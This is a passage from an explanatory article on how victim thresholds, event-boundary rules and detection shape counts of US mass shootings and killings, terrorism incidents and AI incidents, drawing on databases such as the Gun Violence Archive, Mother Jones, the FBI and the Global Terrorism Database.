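# How changing definitions affect statistics on mass killings and AI incidents

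## How an event becomes a number in a yearly count

Newspapers, advocacy groups, universities and government agencies in the United States keep yearly counts of mass killings and mass shootings. More recently, other groups have begun to count harms in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays a part. These counts depend partly on the definitions used, although readers tend to take a rise in a count for a rise in danger. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that one month into 2024 the country had had 32 mass shootings, five, or none, depending on the source.

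Two weeks later Sherman (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported a similar spread and named the databases. The Gun Violence Archive had recorded 49 mass shootings so far that year. A database that the Associated Press (AP) and USA Today run with Northeastern University had seven mass killings, and the magazine Mother Jones had no mass shootings. On February 14 a shooting in Kansas City had killed one person and injured 22. The Gun Violence Archive counted it because its threshold is four people shot. The shooting did not qualify for the other two lists because the AP database requires four deaths and Mother Jones requires three.

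No official definition settles which events count. Congress has defined "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident, but that law concerns federal help for local investigators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024). Sources also disagree about whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) defines "mass shooting". Sherman says it does, with a threshold of four deaths, while The Trace and the Gun Violence Archive's *General Methodology* both say it does not.

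### The databases

Ten sources supply most of the counts at issue. Six cover the United States, one covers terrorism worldwide, and three cover AI.

- The Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit founded in 2013, logs gun violence of every kind from police, media and government sources, and marks the larger shootings as mass shootings.
- Mother Jones keeps an open list of indiscriminate public shootings, with cases going back to 1982.
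- Everytown for Gun Safety, an advocacy group for gun control, compiles mass shootings from media reports and from police and court records.
- The FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report holds details of homicides that local police agencies choose to send in.
- The FBI's active-shooter series covers attacks since 2000 in which someone was trying to kill people in a populated area, with no minimum number of victims.
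- The AP, USA Today and Northeastern database covers killings of four or more people within 24 hours, by any weapon, since 2006.
- The Global Terrorism Database, at the University of Maryland, covers terrorist attacks around the world.
- The AI Incident Database (AIID) consists of entries that human editors write from public reports.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws its entries automatically from the news.
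- AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a public repository that takes in controversies as well as incidents.

An "incident" here means a harmful or nearly harmful event that counts as one unit in a database. The entry for it is a "record", and one record may be based on many news reports.

### Four decisions

Four decisions determine how an event is counted in a yearly total. One is the victim threshold, the minimum number of people who must be killed or injured for an event to count. Most lists of killings set one. The Kansas City shooting met a threshold of four people shot, but not one of four people killed.

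Compilers must also decide where one event ends and another begins, using a rule about time, place and actors called the event boundary. Suppose a man shoots dead two relatives at home in the morning and two strangers in a shop across town that afternoon. The AP, USA Today and Northeastern database allows 24 hours, so its compilers could record one mass killing with four dead. The Gun Violence Archive requires a single event "at the same general time and location". An editor who read those words strictly would see two double shootings, neither large enough to count. An FBI study of the years 2000 to 2013, cited by the Congressional Research Service, identified nine actual attacks in which the killer began with family members and then went on to a more public place.

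Whether an event is counted also depends on the category. Sherman and Ramirez Uribe (2023), in *What counts as a “mass shooting”?*, point out that the AP, USA Today and Northeastern database includes the 2022 University of Idaho stabbings, which count as a mass killing but not as a mass shooting. Motive can also determine whether an event is counted. Mother Jones leaves out armed robberies and gang violence, whereas the Gun Violence Archive makes no distinction by circumstance.

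Finally, an event can be counted only if somebody finds it. In January 2017 a gunman killed five people at the airport in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Although the attack was well known and no definition excluded it, Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2019), in *Describing a "mass shooting"*, could not find it in the FBI's homicide data for that year. They explain that few Florida police agencies report to the FBI's programme, which is voluntary.

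An inclusion rule is the test, written down or applied out of habit, that determines whether an event enters a database. The threshold and the category make up most of this rule.

### The arithmetic of a count

A single equation ties these decisions to the world outside the database:

recorded count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share found × share admitted by the rule

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm. For cars it might be miles driven, for a chatbot the number of conversations, and for killings the number of people living in a country for a year. Most readers want to know the second factor, because it measures how dangerous each mile or conversation is. The share found is the fraction of harmful events that the compilers learn about. The share admitted is the fraction of those events that pass the inclusion rule.

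Suppose people use a product 1,000,000 times in a year and one use in 10,000 does harm. That makes 100 harmful events. If the compilers find 20 percent of them, they have 20 events, and if half of those meet the inclusion rule, the database gains 10 records. Doubling any one of these four factors while the other three stay the same raises the number of records to 20.

| Case | Uses | Harmful events per use | Share found | Share admitted | Records |
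|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Twice the use | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Twice the danger | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Twice the detection | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| A rule twice as wide | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 100% | 20 |

The last column is the same in all four lower rows, so it cannot show that the product became more dangerous to use in only one of them. If all four factors rise by half, the count rises about fivefold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1), although a single use is only 50% more dangerous. The count can also hide an improvement, since the total stays at 10 if the product becomes half as dangerous while compilers become twice as good at finding harm.

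The equation is true by definition, but it can be misapplied by assuming that one factor changes while the others stay fixed. Compilers usually find the worst events first, because those get the most coverage. Suppose a wider search raises the number of events found from 20 to 40, but the new ones are mostly minor and only five of them pass the rule. The count then rises from 10 to 15 instead of 20, because the share of events found has doubled but the share of those admitted has fallen from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

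The event boundary determines what counts as one harmful event, so it affects the equation's second factor, the number of harmful events per use. If editors begin to split each event into two, that number doubles even though no more people have been harmed. Where a victim threshold applies, splitting an event may leave both halves below the threshold, which lowers the count.

The Congressional Research Service came close to isolating the last factor, the counting rule, when it applied twelve definitions of a mass shooting to the Gun Violence Archive's data for 2014 to 2023. The narrowest definition required four deaths in a public and more or less indiscriminate attack unconnected with other crime or family violence, and it gave 99 incidents. The broadest included every case in which a shooter targeted several people, even if no one was hit, and it gave 10,580. The country, decade and archive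 were the same, so the hundredfold difference comes from the rule.

The lists disagree even under the same definition. Booty and colleagues applied a threshold of four people killed to the lists for 2017. Everytown had 18 such shootings and the FBI's homicide data had 22, but only ten were on both lists. Gaps in police reporting account for some of the mismatch, and errors account for some of the rest. For example, the FBI's data wrongly recorded seven deaths in a shooting in Jonesboro, Arkansas, which put it over the threshold. The Gun Violence Archive, which linked to a news article, recorded one death and six injuries.

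The share of incidents found can also depend on very few people. In the AI Incident Database's published tally of contributors, one editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents, anonymous contributors with 156 combined, and the next named person with 93. If Atherton had more or less time for this work, the yearly count would probably change.

### Written changes and unwritten drift

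The share of events counted can change in two ways. Both are called definitional drift, which means a change over time in what a category includes. In the simpler case, the compilers change the rule and announce it. Mother Jones (2012) states in its database that the baseline for deaths is different for cases from January 2013 on. In 2016, the Gun Violence Archive announced that the yearly lists on a companion site would no longer count the shooter among the victims.

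Everytown for Gun Safety's figures show how much a new definition can change a count. *Twelve Years of Mass Shootings in the United States* (2021) defined a mass shooting as one in which at least four people were shot and killed. It counted 240 between 2009 and 2020, with 1,363 people killed and 947 wounded, or about 190 victims a year. Everytown now counts incidents in which four or more people are shot, whether or not they die. Its later page, *Mass Shootings*, gives a total of more than 19,000 victims for 2015 to 2022, or about 2,400 a year. The two periods share six years, so a change in the violence itself cannot explain much of this twelvefold gap. Someone who joined the two series without reading the definitions would mistake the gap for a huge rise in violence.

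Practice can also depart from a written rule. Everytown for Gun Safety's *Understanding the Mass Shooting Database* sets the definition at four people shot, but the list of weapons it describes starts at five because police and media reports so seldom identify the guns. Everytown discloses this difference, which users could not have learned from the definition alone.

Unwritten drift occurs when editors gradually become more generous or stricter about what fits a definition while its wording stays the same. Nobody announces the change, and often nobody notices it. Young databases are especially prone to this. The AI Incident Database has a working definition, but its editors describe their early collection as intentionally broad, ask people to submit an event when in doubt, and hope to "converge on a shared criteria" by looking at the submissions. This is a reasonable way to begin in a field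 without settled categories, but it means that similar events from early and later years may have been judged by different criteria, with no amendment to mark the difference.

A written change to a rule is easier to correct for than a gradual change in how editors apply it. In the example of the 1,000,000 uses, a written amendment that raised the share of events admitted from 50 to 75 percent would lift the count from 10 to 15 in one year. An analyst could look up the date, apply both rules to the same events and correct for the jump. If editors instead grew more lenient by five percentage points a year, the count would rise by one a year from 10 to 15. On a chart, this would look as if the events themselves were steadily becoming more common, and the analyst would have no amendment date to look up.

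Both kinds of change matter more when events are rare, because a few borderline cases make up a large part of a small total. *U.S. mass killings are down in 2025* (Boone, 2025) reported that the AP, USA Today and Northeastern database listed 17 mass killings in early December 2025. Two cases more or fewer would have changed that total by 12 percent. *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (Axios, 2025) put the Gun Violence Archive's total at that date at 381, which two cases would have changed by about half of one percent.

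## How many victims an event must have to count

### From four killed to four shot

The oldest American threshold, four deaths, comes from a scheme the FBI drew up in the 1980s to classify killers with several victims. The FBI defined mass murder as the killing of four or more people in one event and one place. It used spree and serial murder for killers who moved between places or let time pass between killings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI restated its definition in 2008 and kept the number four. The Trace reports that researchers generally agreed on four deaths until the early 2010s. The number seems to be a convention, since the Congressional Research Service could find no research-based reason to prefer any particular number of deaths.

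After the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, Congress set its threshold at three deaths in the Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2012. The law also lets local police ask for federal help after an attempted mass killing, so three deaths are not required. In 2022 Congress used the same number for shootings in a law on benefits for police officers, firefighters and chaplains who claim post-traumatic stress as a line-of-duty injury.

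Even specialists mix up the two thresholds. Booty and colleagues put the minimum at three victims and the Congressional Research Service puts it at four, though both quote the FBI's definition of mass murder from the same 2008 publication.

*Mass Killings Across America* (2019) also points out that the law does not specify whether a killer who dies counts as one of the three. Lists of shootings differ on this. Mass Shooting Tracker, which is crowd-sourced, includes the shooter "because suicide matters", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas the Gun Violence Archive leaves the shooter out. If a man shot three relatives and then himself, the shooting would therefore be only on the first list, although both have a threshold of four.

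Mother Jones started its list in 2012 with a threshold of four deaths, which it attributed to the FBI and leading criminologists. When the federal law set the threshold at three, the magazine lowered its own to match, but only for attacks from January 2013 on. Cases from 1982 to 2012 still need four deaths. Bridges, Tober and Brazzell (2023), in *Database discrepancies in understanding the burden of mass shootings*, found 57 cases on the list for 2013 to 2020, of which 38 had at least four deaths. The other 19 qualified only under the new threshold, which made the list for those years 50% longer than it would have been under the old one.

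News outlets that reuse the list do not always mention the change. The broadcaster PRI, in *Mass shootings in the US, 1982 - 2016*, printed both thresholds with its chart. But NBC DFW's *These Are The People Who Have Died in Mass Shootings* (2022) labelled the whole series since 1982 as incidents with three or more killed, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the cases from 1982 to 2017 as shootings with at least four killed. Each label fits only part of the series, and neither shows that the threshold changed in 2013.

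The Gun Violence Archive kept the number four but applied it to people shot, whether or not anyone dies. It calls this rule "FBI derived", although the FBI's definition concerned deaths. It says it includes survivors because the injured deserve to count equally with the dead. A tracker built by members of a Reddit forum already used the same threshold of four people injured or killed, according to the journalist Mark Follman, quoted in Townhall (2015). The tracker's founder told Follman that he had decided "all by myself" to change the country's definition of a mass shooting.

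Mass Shooting Tracker's volunteers give a medical reason for the same choice. They argue that a shooting 50 miles from the nearest trauma centre is much more likely to become a mass murder than one within five miles. They set the threshold at four because people commonly understand mass murder as four or more killed.

Counting everyone shot, instead of only those killed, changes the number of events far more than lowering the threshold from four deaths to three. In the Gun Violence Archive's data for 2014 to 2023, the Congressional Research Service found 258 shootings with four or more people killed and 4,585 with four or more killed or injured, about eighteen times as many.

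Counts based on different definitions can still move together. Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor (2026) report in *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* that the Gun Violence Archive's total fell from a peak of 690 in 2021 to 407 in 2025. Killings with four or more deaths also fell in 2025, to their lowest level in nearly two decades.

### One threshold for every list

Booty and colleagues took the 2017 data and removed every event with fewer than four people killed from each list except the FBI's active-shooter series. If the threshold explained all the disagreement between lists, the filtered lists should have matched. Bridges and colleagues later repeated the test for 2013 to 2020 and included the FBI series.

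| List | Its own threshold | 2017, own rule | 2017, four killed | 2013–2020, own rule | 2013–2020, four killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive | 4 shot | 346 | 24 | 2,950 | 211 |
| FBI homicide file | 4 killed (set by the researchers) | 22 | 22 | 210 | 210 |
| Everytown | 4 killed (at the time) | 18 | 18 | 157 | 157 |
| Mother Jones | 3 killed | 11 | 5 | 57 | 38 |
| FBI active-shooter series | none | 28 | not tested | 208 | 42 |

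Counting only events with at least four deaths shrinks the gap between the longest and shortest lists of mass shootings for 2017 from 335 events to 19. The Gun Violence Archive's list loses 322 events, or 93 percent, and Mother Jones's loses six. The events removed from the archive's list account for 246 of its 437 deaths, more than half, and for 1,317 injuries.

The totals came closer together, although Everytown and the FBI's homicide file still had only ten shootings in common. Mother Jones's list remained far shorter than the others because it includes only indiscriminate attacks in public places.

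The FBI's file lacked the Fort Lauderdale airport shooting, a workplace shooting in Orlando, and the attack on a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Booty and colleagues counted 27 people killed in the Texas attack and could not explain why it was missing.

Besides the Jonesboro error, the file undercounts the deaths in the Las Vegas concert shooting. Booty and colleagues found that shooting, in which 58 people died, in all four of the lists they compared, but the FBI's 22 shootings have only 109 deaths in total. If the other 21 had four deaths each, or 84 in total, at most 25 would be left for Las Vegas, so the file must have recorded fewer than half of the deaths there. Booty and colleagues also found Gun Violence Archive entries that included the suspect among the victims, contrary to the archive's own rule, and expired links to news articles kept them from checking some of these.

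Over the longer period, Bridges and colleagues identified 3,155 separate incidents on at least one of the five lists. Only 25, or 0.8 percent, were on all five. After they applied the threshold of four deaths, 307 incidents remained, of which 25 were on all five lists.

They take this as a sign that the discrepancies persist under a common definition, but the unchanged 25 is weak evidence for that. Everytown's list and the FBI extract contained only events with four or more deaths to begin with, so the filter could not remove any event that was on all five lists. Comparing Everytown with the Gun Violence Archive gives better evidence. Both accept any location and any motive, so with the same threshold they should have contained nearly the same shootings, but Everytown had 157 and the archive 211. Even the archive lacked almost a third of the 307, though some of those may be errors like the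 one in Jonesboro.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A count of events with four or more deaths depends on how many people a gunman hits and how many of them survive. If a larger share of victims survives, the count can fall even if the number of shootings and the number of people shot in each one stay the same.

Suppose a year has 100 shootings in which a gunman hits six people, and each victim dies with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of the six die is the number of ways to choose *k* people from six, multiplied by *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁶⁻ᵏ. There are 15 ways to choose four people, six ways to choose five, and one way to choose all six.

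| Deaths among six people shot | Each dies with probability 0.5 | Each dies with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 23.4% | 13.8% |
| Exactly 5 | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| All 6 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 or more | 34.4% | 17.9% |

A list with a threshold of four deaths would shrink by 48 percent, from about 34 entries to 18, while the expected number of deaths would fall by only 20 percent, from 300 to 240. With a threshold of three deaths, the list would shrink by 31 percent, from about 66 entries to 46. A list of shootings in which four people were hit would have 100 entries in both years.

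Older lists of mass shootings show a death rate of roughly 0.5. According to *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings*, some 1,023 to 1,056 people were shot in such attacks from 1983 to 2013, and between 507 and 547 of them died. But those attacks were listed because many people died in them, so the rate is too high for shootings in general. About one in five of the victims on the Gun Violence Archive's list for 2017 died.

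With a lower starting death rate, the count is smaller and even more sensitive to changes in that rate. If one victim in six dies, a shooting with six victims has a 0.9 percent chance of reaching four deaths, and a 20 percent cut in the death rate reduces that chance by more than half. Victims of the same attack share a gun, a gunman and a distance to the hospital, so their chances of dying are not independent. That changes the size of the effect, but a lower death rate would still mean fewer events with four or more deaths.

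Harris, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Murder and Medicine*, argued that improving medicine had held down American homicide for four decades by keeping more assault victims alive. They treated a homicide as an aggravated assault in which the victim died, and measured lethality as the share of all such assaults that ended in death. They found that lethality fell by 2.5 to 4.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1999. Using county data on physicians, hospitals, trauma centres and regional trauma systems, they attributed the decline mainly to better trauma care and found that the other explanations they examined had at best a modest influence. For gun assaults, a compilation by Hoffman, in *Murder & Medicine*, gives their lethality figures as 15.5 percent in 1964 and 5.4 percent in 1999.

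The main challenge came from Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*. Using the same police data, Eckberg reproduced the decline, from 55.7 deaths per 1,000 cases in 1960 to 16.7 in 1999, a fall of 70 percent. But the result depends on the number of aggravated assaults, and Eckberg argues that police came to record more of the minor ones. Emergency call centres and computerised records made assaults easier to log, and domestic violence laws reduced officers' discretion. A survey of victims from 1992 to 1998 indicated that 71 percent of aggravated assaults caused no injury and 12 percent caused a serious one. Recording more minor assaults lowers the measured death rate even if wounded people are no more likely to survive. Harris and colleagues may therefore have credited medicine with a decline that came from a gradual change in what police counted as aggravated assault.

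Eckberg instead counted serious injuries, such as gunshot wounds, stab wounds and broken bones, using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of households about crimes they have suffered. On that measure, there were about 59 deaths per 1,000 cases in both 1973 and 1999. Eckberg also cites a 2007 Canadian replication by Andresen, in which the decline after 1980 disappeared when Andresen used narrower measures of serious assault.

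Medicine may still have made a difference. The survey began in 1973, so it does not cover the first 13 years of the decline, and it reaches young Black men, who face a high risk of violence, less well than other groups. Deadlier guns may also have offset better care. Eckberg's review of hospital research suggests a moderate effect, with major trauma centres commonly reducing deaths among injured patients by 15 to 20 percent. The fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example is a 20 percent reduction, at the top of that range. It is probably too large for everyone shot, because 58 percent of the people killed with guns in the United States from 1992 to 1995 died before receiving medical care.

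Lethality can also rise. *Assessment of Case Fatality Rates and Overall Prevalence of Firearm Violence* (Brantingham, Tita and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of gun-assault victims who died in California rose from 22.2 percent in 2005 to 25.2 percent in 2019, although gun assaults and gun homicides both became less common. *Incidence, Distribution, and Lethality of Firearm Injuries in California* (Spitzer, Pear and colleagues, 2020) found a similar rise for all gun injuries up to 2015 but a stable death rate among patients in hospital care. This suggests that wounds became deadlier, not that treatment got worse. One possible cause is the spread of larger-calibre guns, which *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* links to more severe wounds.

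California's rates come mostly from ordinary assaults, so they can only illustrate what might happen in mass shootings. In a shooting with six victims, a rise in the death rate from 22.2 to 25.2 percent would raise the chance of four or more deaths from about 2.5 to 3.9 percent. A list with a threshold of four deaths would then grow by more than half, even if the number of shootings stayed the same.

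National estimates of the rise in lethality vary widely with the choice of denominator. The Council on Criminal Justice found that gun violence was five times as lethal in 2020 as in 1994. It compared killings with assaults that people reported in surveys, whereas the California researchers compared killings with gunshot injuries in hospital records.

### Counting deaths or counting people shot

The main practical argument for counting deaths is that officials record them more completely than injuries. Death certificates cover homicides across the country, but no comprehensive national source covers people who survive a shooting. *Assessing the Gun Violence Archive as an Epidemiologic Data Source* (Gobaud, Mehranbod and colleagues, 2023) compared the archive with police records in four cities from 2015 to 2020. The archive contained 81 percent of the shootings that police had recorded, and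 its coverage improved over the period. Most of the victims it missed had been shot alone, so it probably captures mass shootings better than that figure suggests.

Even when compilers know of a shooting, they may disagree about how many people it wounded. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention* compares federal data on violent deaths with the Gun Violence Archive and other lists. The sources agreed on how many people were shot and survived in only 60 percent of the matched cases. One reason for such differences, according to Mass Shooting Tracker's volunteers, is that reporters sometimes write that four people were shot when a gunman hit three and someone running away knocked over the fourth. Such a mistake is enough to put an event on a list with a threshold of four.

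Supporters of a death threshold also argue that injury and death are different in kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, they believe that using one term for both misleads the public and increases its fear. They add that a lower threshold requires researchers to find many more events, which is hardest for the distant past.

Death counts are not perfectly reliable either, as the FBI's figures for Las Vegas and Jonesboro show, and they are a poor measure of how many people an attack harmed. In 1998 a gunman at Thurston High School in Oregon killed two people at the school and shot 25 others. Jaclyn Schildkraut, director of a gun violence research consortium at the Rockefeller Institute of Government, asked The Trace how anyone could tell that school it had not had a mass shooting. In April 2022 a man fired more than 30 rounds in a crowded New York subway train and wounded ten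 people, none of whom died. Mother Jones had to explain to readers why this attack was not on its list. Schildkraut points out that survival depends on the bullet, where it hits the body and the distance to a trauma centre, and that a victim's survival does not mean the gunman intended it.

Counting people shot also gives researchers more events to study. The 258 shootings with four deaths between 2014 and 2023 amount to about one every two years in an average state, which is very few for judging whether a state law has worked. Booty and colleagues recommend a threshold of four people killed or injured, excluding the perpetrator. The four bills in the 118th Congress that had defined mass shootings by November 2024 also didn't require any deaths, only three or four victims.

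A threshold of four people shot still leaves out attackers who miss. In July 2024 a 16-year-old allegedly fired several times into a group of people at a shopping mall in Davenport, Iowa, injuring two people, including the shooter. Some scholars would count such attacks by intent, with no minimum number of casualties. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018) partly follows this approach. It covers targeted attacks with multiple victims in public or populated places, and by October 2026 it listed 518 shootings since 1966, with 1,745 deaths, or about 3.4 per shooting. Hospital care has less effect on which attacks such a list includes, but its compilers have to judge what an attacker intended, which is harder to check than the number of victims.

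For recent years, counting people shot gives a better trend than counting deaths, because it isn't affected by changes in how many victims survive. For the decades before the Gun Violence Archive began, counting deaths may be the only workable choice. The best records include both numbers for every event, so that researchers can apply either threshold. The Congressional Research Service could extract the 258 shootings with four deaths from the archive's 4,585 because the archive had recorded the dead and the injured separately. The Mother Jones list, however, has no attacks with exactly three deaths before 2013, and adding them would mean searching three decades of news again.

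## Rules on time and place that decide whether killings are one event or several

### Mass, spree and serial killing

The FBI's 1980s scheme, which separated mass murder from spree and serial murder, relied on a "cooling-off period", an interval in which the killer calms down emotionally. Spree murder required at least two victims and two locations, with no such interval between the killings. A spree could be short or long. Serial murder required at least three separate events with a cooling-off period between them.

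The scheme set no length for a cooling-off period. *What Are We Talking About?* (Sandel and Martaindale, 2022) cites one definition of spree killing as three or more deaths, usually within 30 days and typically during another felony such as a robbery. Some criminologists therefore classify killings as serial murder once they span 30 days. Under these rules, a man who killed one person on each of days 1, 2 and 29 would be a spree killer, but he would be a serial killer if he had killed the third victim a few days later.

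In 2005 the FBI brought 135 specialists to San Antonio to agree on a definition of serial murder. Most of them wanted to drop spree murder as a category, because the cooling-off period set arbitrary limits and the label did not help the police. Researchers wanted a fixed number of victims to select cases consistently, while police preferred a low number so they could commit resources to a possible series sooner. The attendees settled on two or more victims killed by the same offender "in separate events". This definition removed the cooling-off period but did not specify how far apart two killings must be to count as separate.

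Evidence on the time between murders doesn't supply a natural limit for separating one event from several. *A study of serial homicide time intervals* examined 2,837 intervals between murders by 1,012 American offenders. Between 10 and 10,000 days, the intervals follow a power law. Longer intervals become steadily rarer, without the cluster that would be expected if killers had a typical cooling-off time. A limit of 30 days therefore doesn't match any break in the data, and neither would any other limit in that range. However, everyone in the sample was classed as a serial killer, so the study cannot show whether a natural gap separates serial killers from people who kill four victims in an afternoon.

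### The wording of the rules

Database compilers mostly use time and place rather than judge a killer's emotional state. START, the University of Maryland terrorism research centre that compiles the Global Terrorism Database, gives the most detailed rule in its *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). The Congressional Research Service quotes the three American rules in the table.

| Source of the rule | What makes killings one event | Limit on time | Limit on distance |
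|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive | "same general time and location" | not given in hours | not given in miles |
| AP, USA Today and Northeastern | "within a 24-hour period" | 24 hours | none |
| 2022 federal law on officers' benefits | "during one event" and in "close proximity" | not given in hours | not given in miles |
| Global Terrorism Database | same "geographic and temporal point" | any break in time | any break in place |

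Only the 24-hour rule sets a numerical limit. It doesn't restrict distance, so if a killer drove several hundred miles between victims, the deaths could still count as one mass killing.

In START's examples, four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city count as four incidents. A bombing followed the next day by a gun attack on police at the scene counts as two. But if militants shoot five guards at the edge of an oil refinery and then blow up the refinery, that counts as one incident, because they acted continuously at one site. A single incident, such as a hijacking or kidnapping, can last for days.

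If reports do not give the time between attacks or their exact locations, coders record the attacks as a single incident. This default could make the count rise over time even if the number of attacks stays the same, because more detailed news coverage would give coders grounds to separate attacks that they would once have entered as one.

Some compilers do the opposite. Johnston's Archive's *Selected terrorist attacks and related incidents worldwide*, a private list, counts coordinated attacks on a single day as one incident. START's *9/11, Ten Years Later* (2011) classed 13.7 percent of terrorist attacks in the United States as parts of coordinated attacks, so about one entry in seven might merge with another under the private list's rule.

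### Three hard cases

On April 16, 2007, a student at Virginia Tech killed two people in a dormitory and, about two hours later, 30 more in a classroom building. The FBI lists the attack as a mass murder, although it describes mass murder as having no distinctive time period between the killings. Under a 24-hour rule, the attack is one event with 32 victims. A rule requiring the same time and place would split it into two events, and the dormitory shooting would have too few deaths for a list with a threshold of three or four. Such a list would have one entry under either rule, and its death toll would change only from 32 to 30, because nearly all the victims died in one building.

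Rules on time and place affect how the sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., in October 2002 are classified. John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo shot 13 people over three weeks and killed ten of them. The FBI treats the case as serial murder, while some criminologists call the two men spree killers. According to the Open Oregon textbook chapter *Mass Murder*, they killed one person on October 2 and five on October 3. The other four victims died on four separate days.

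Under a 24-hour rule, the five killings on October 3 in the 2002 Washington sniper attacks count as a mass killing. Compilers would have to check the time of the October 2 killing to see whether it fell in the same 24 hours, and they would leave out the four later deaths. Under a rule that requires a single location, there is no mass killing, because the snipers shot their victims in different places. If the whole series counts as one event, it has ten deaths.

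The attacks of September 11, 2001, could count as one, two, three or four events depending on the counting rules, John Wigle wrote in a description of the US government's terrorism database in Perspectives on Terrorism (2010). Analysts had to decide whether the World Trade Center was one attack or two, and whether the Pentagon was a separate one.

START, drawing on the Global Terrorism Database, describes the September 11 attacks as "four coordinated incidents". It counts 2,764 deaths at the World Trade Center and on the two planes that hit it, 189 at the Pentagon and on its plane, and 44 in the Pennsylvania crash. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, describes the attacks as three of the four deadliest on American territory since 1970, which is consistent with separate entries for the two towers. START defines a mass-casualty attack as one with more than 25 deaths. All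 four incidents pass that threshold, so counting them separately rather than as one attack adds three mass-casualty attacks to the 2001 total without changing the number of deaths.

### One occurrence or two at the World Trade Center

Insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center spent five years in court over whether the attack on the towers was one occurrence or two. Silverstein Properties had leased the site for 99 years and, in July 2001, insured it with about two dozen companies for roughly $3.5 billion "per occurrence". The loss far exceeded that amount. The company and the other owners could recover up to $3.5 billion for one occurrence or up to $7 billion for two.

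The planes struck about 17 minutes apart, at 8:46 and 9:03 am, according to *New York, United States of America, September 2001*, an account by the Australian disaster institute AIDR. The dispute was over the wording of the insurance. Most insurers had agreed to provide cover but had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to work out which terms applied to each insurer.

A federal appeals court compared two of the forms in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003). The broker's form defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", regardless of the time or area over which they happened. The court ruled that the destruction was one occurrence under this definition as a matter of law. A form from the insurer Travelers did not define "occurrence", and the court refused to rule that the attacks were necessarily two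 occurrences under it, leaving the question to a jury.

The two forms led to different verdicts. On May 3, 2004, a jury found for the insurer Swiss Re, according to its lawyers' account, Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006). Swiss Re and the other insurers bound by the broker's form owed for one occurrence. That December, another jury found two occurrences under the terms that applied to nine other insurers. Bagli (2004) reported in the New York Times that this doubled what Silverstein could collect from the nine, to as much as $2.2 billion.

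The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. It saw no error in the different results, because the forms had been "designed with different interests in mind". Claims Journal (2006) reported that Silverstein was entitled to about $4.6 billion, which matches one payment of the full $3.5 billion plus a second payment of the nine insurers' $1.1 billion.

### How the boundary and the threshold interact

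The US government's terrorism report for 2004 counted only international attacks that were "significant", meaning that they killed or seriously injured someone or did at least $10,000 of damage. Whether incidents met this minimum sometimes depended on whether they were treated as one event. Wigle describes in Perspectives on Terrorism how bombs hit four cash machines belonging to one bank in Turkey that May. The total damage was probably more than $10,000, but analysts could include the four bombings only if they could show that these were a single coordinated attack, which would have added one to the count.

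The requirement that an attack be international had a similar effect. In August 2004, Chechen bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in a coordinated attack. The report counted only the plane carrying two Israeli passengers, because their presence made that bombing international. If analysts had treated the two bombings as one event, the report would have covered the dead on both planes. The agency responsible, the National Counterterrorism Center, later dropped both requirements. Only 651 of the 3,195 terrorist incidents it recorded for 2004 had met them.

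This example shows how the two rules combine. Suppose a man kills two people at one house, two at a second house ten hours later, and two at a third 20 hours after that, for a total of six people over 30 hours. The table compares this case with one in which he kills three people at each house. The 24 hours start with the first killing, and any killing after those 24 hours starts a new event.

| Victims | Boundary rule | Deaths in each event | Events with 3 or more deaths | Events with 4 or more deaths |
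|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, two at each site | Single site | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Six, two at each site | 24 hours | 4, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Six, two at each site | Whole spree | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine, three at each site | Single site | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nine, three at each site | 24 hours | 6, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nine, three at each site | Whole spree | 9 | 1 | 1 |

With six victims, a threshold of three gives the same result as a threshold of four. The single-site rule leaves all six deaths off the list, and either of the looser rules adds them as one event.

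Suppose nine people are killed in a spree, three at each of three sites. With a threshold of three deaths, this is three events under the single-site rule and one under the whole-spree rule. With a threshold of four, it is no events under the single-site rule and one under the whole-spree rule. An analyst who knows only that compilers loosened their event boundary therefore cannot tell whether the count rose or fell. Lowering the threshold while the boundary stays the same, by contrast, can add events but never remove them.

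Even a 24-hour limit can be read in several ways. Suppose the first two of the six killings happen at 8 pm on Monday, the next two at 6 am on Tuesday and the last two at 2 am on Wednesday. If "24 hours" means a calendar day, there are two deaths on each of three days and no mass killing. If the period starts with the first killing, there is one mass killing with four deaths. If each killing extends the event for another 24 hours, there is one mass killing with six deaths. The case qualifies under an ordinary reading of the AP, USA Today and Northeastern definition, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the toll is four or six.

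### Why compilers can apply these rules to killings

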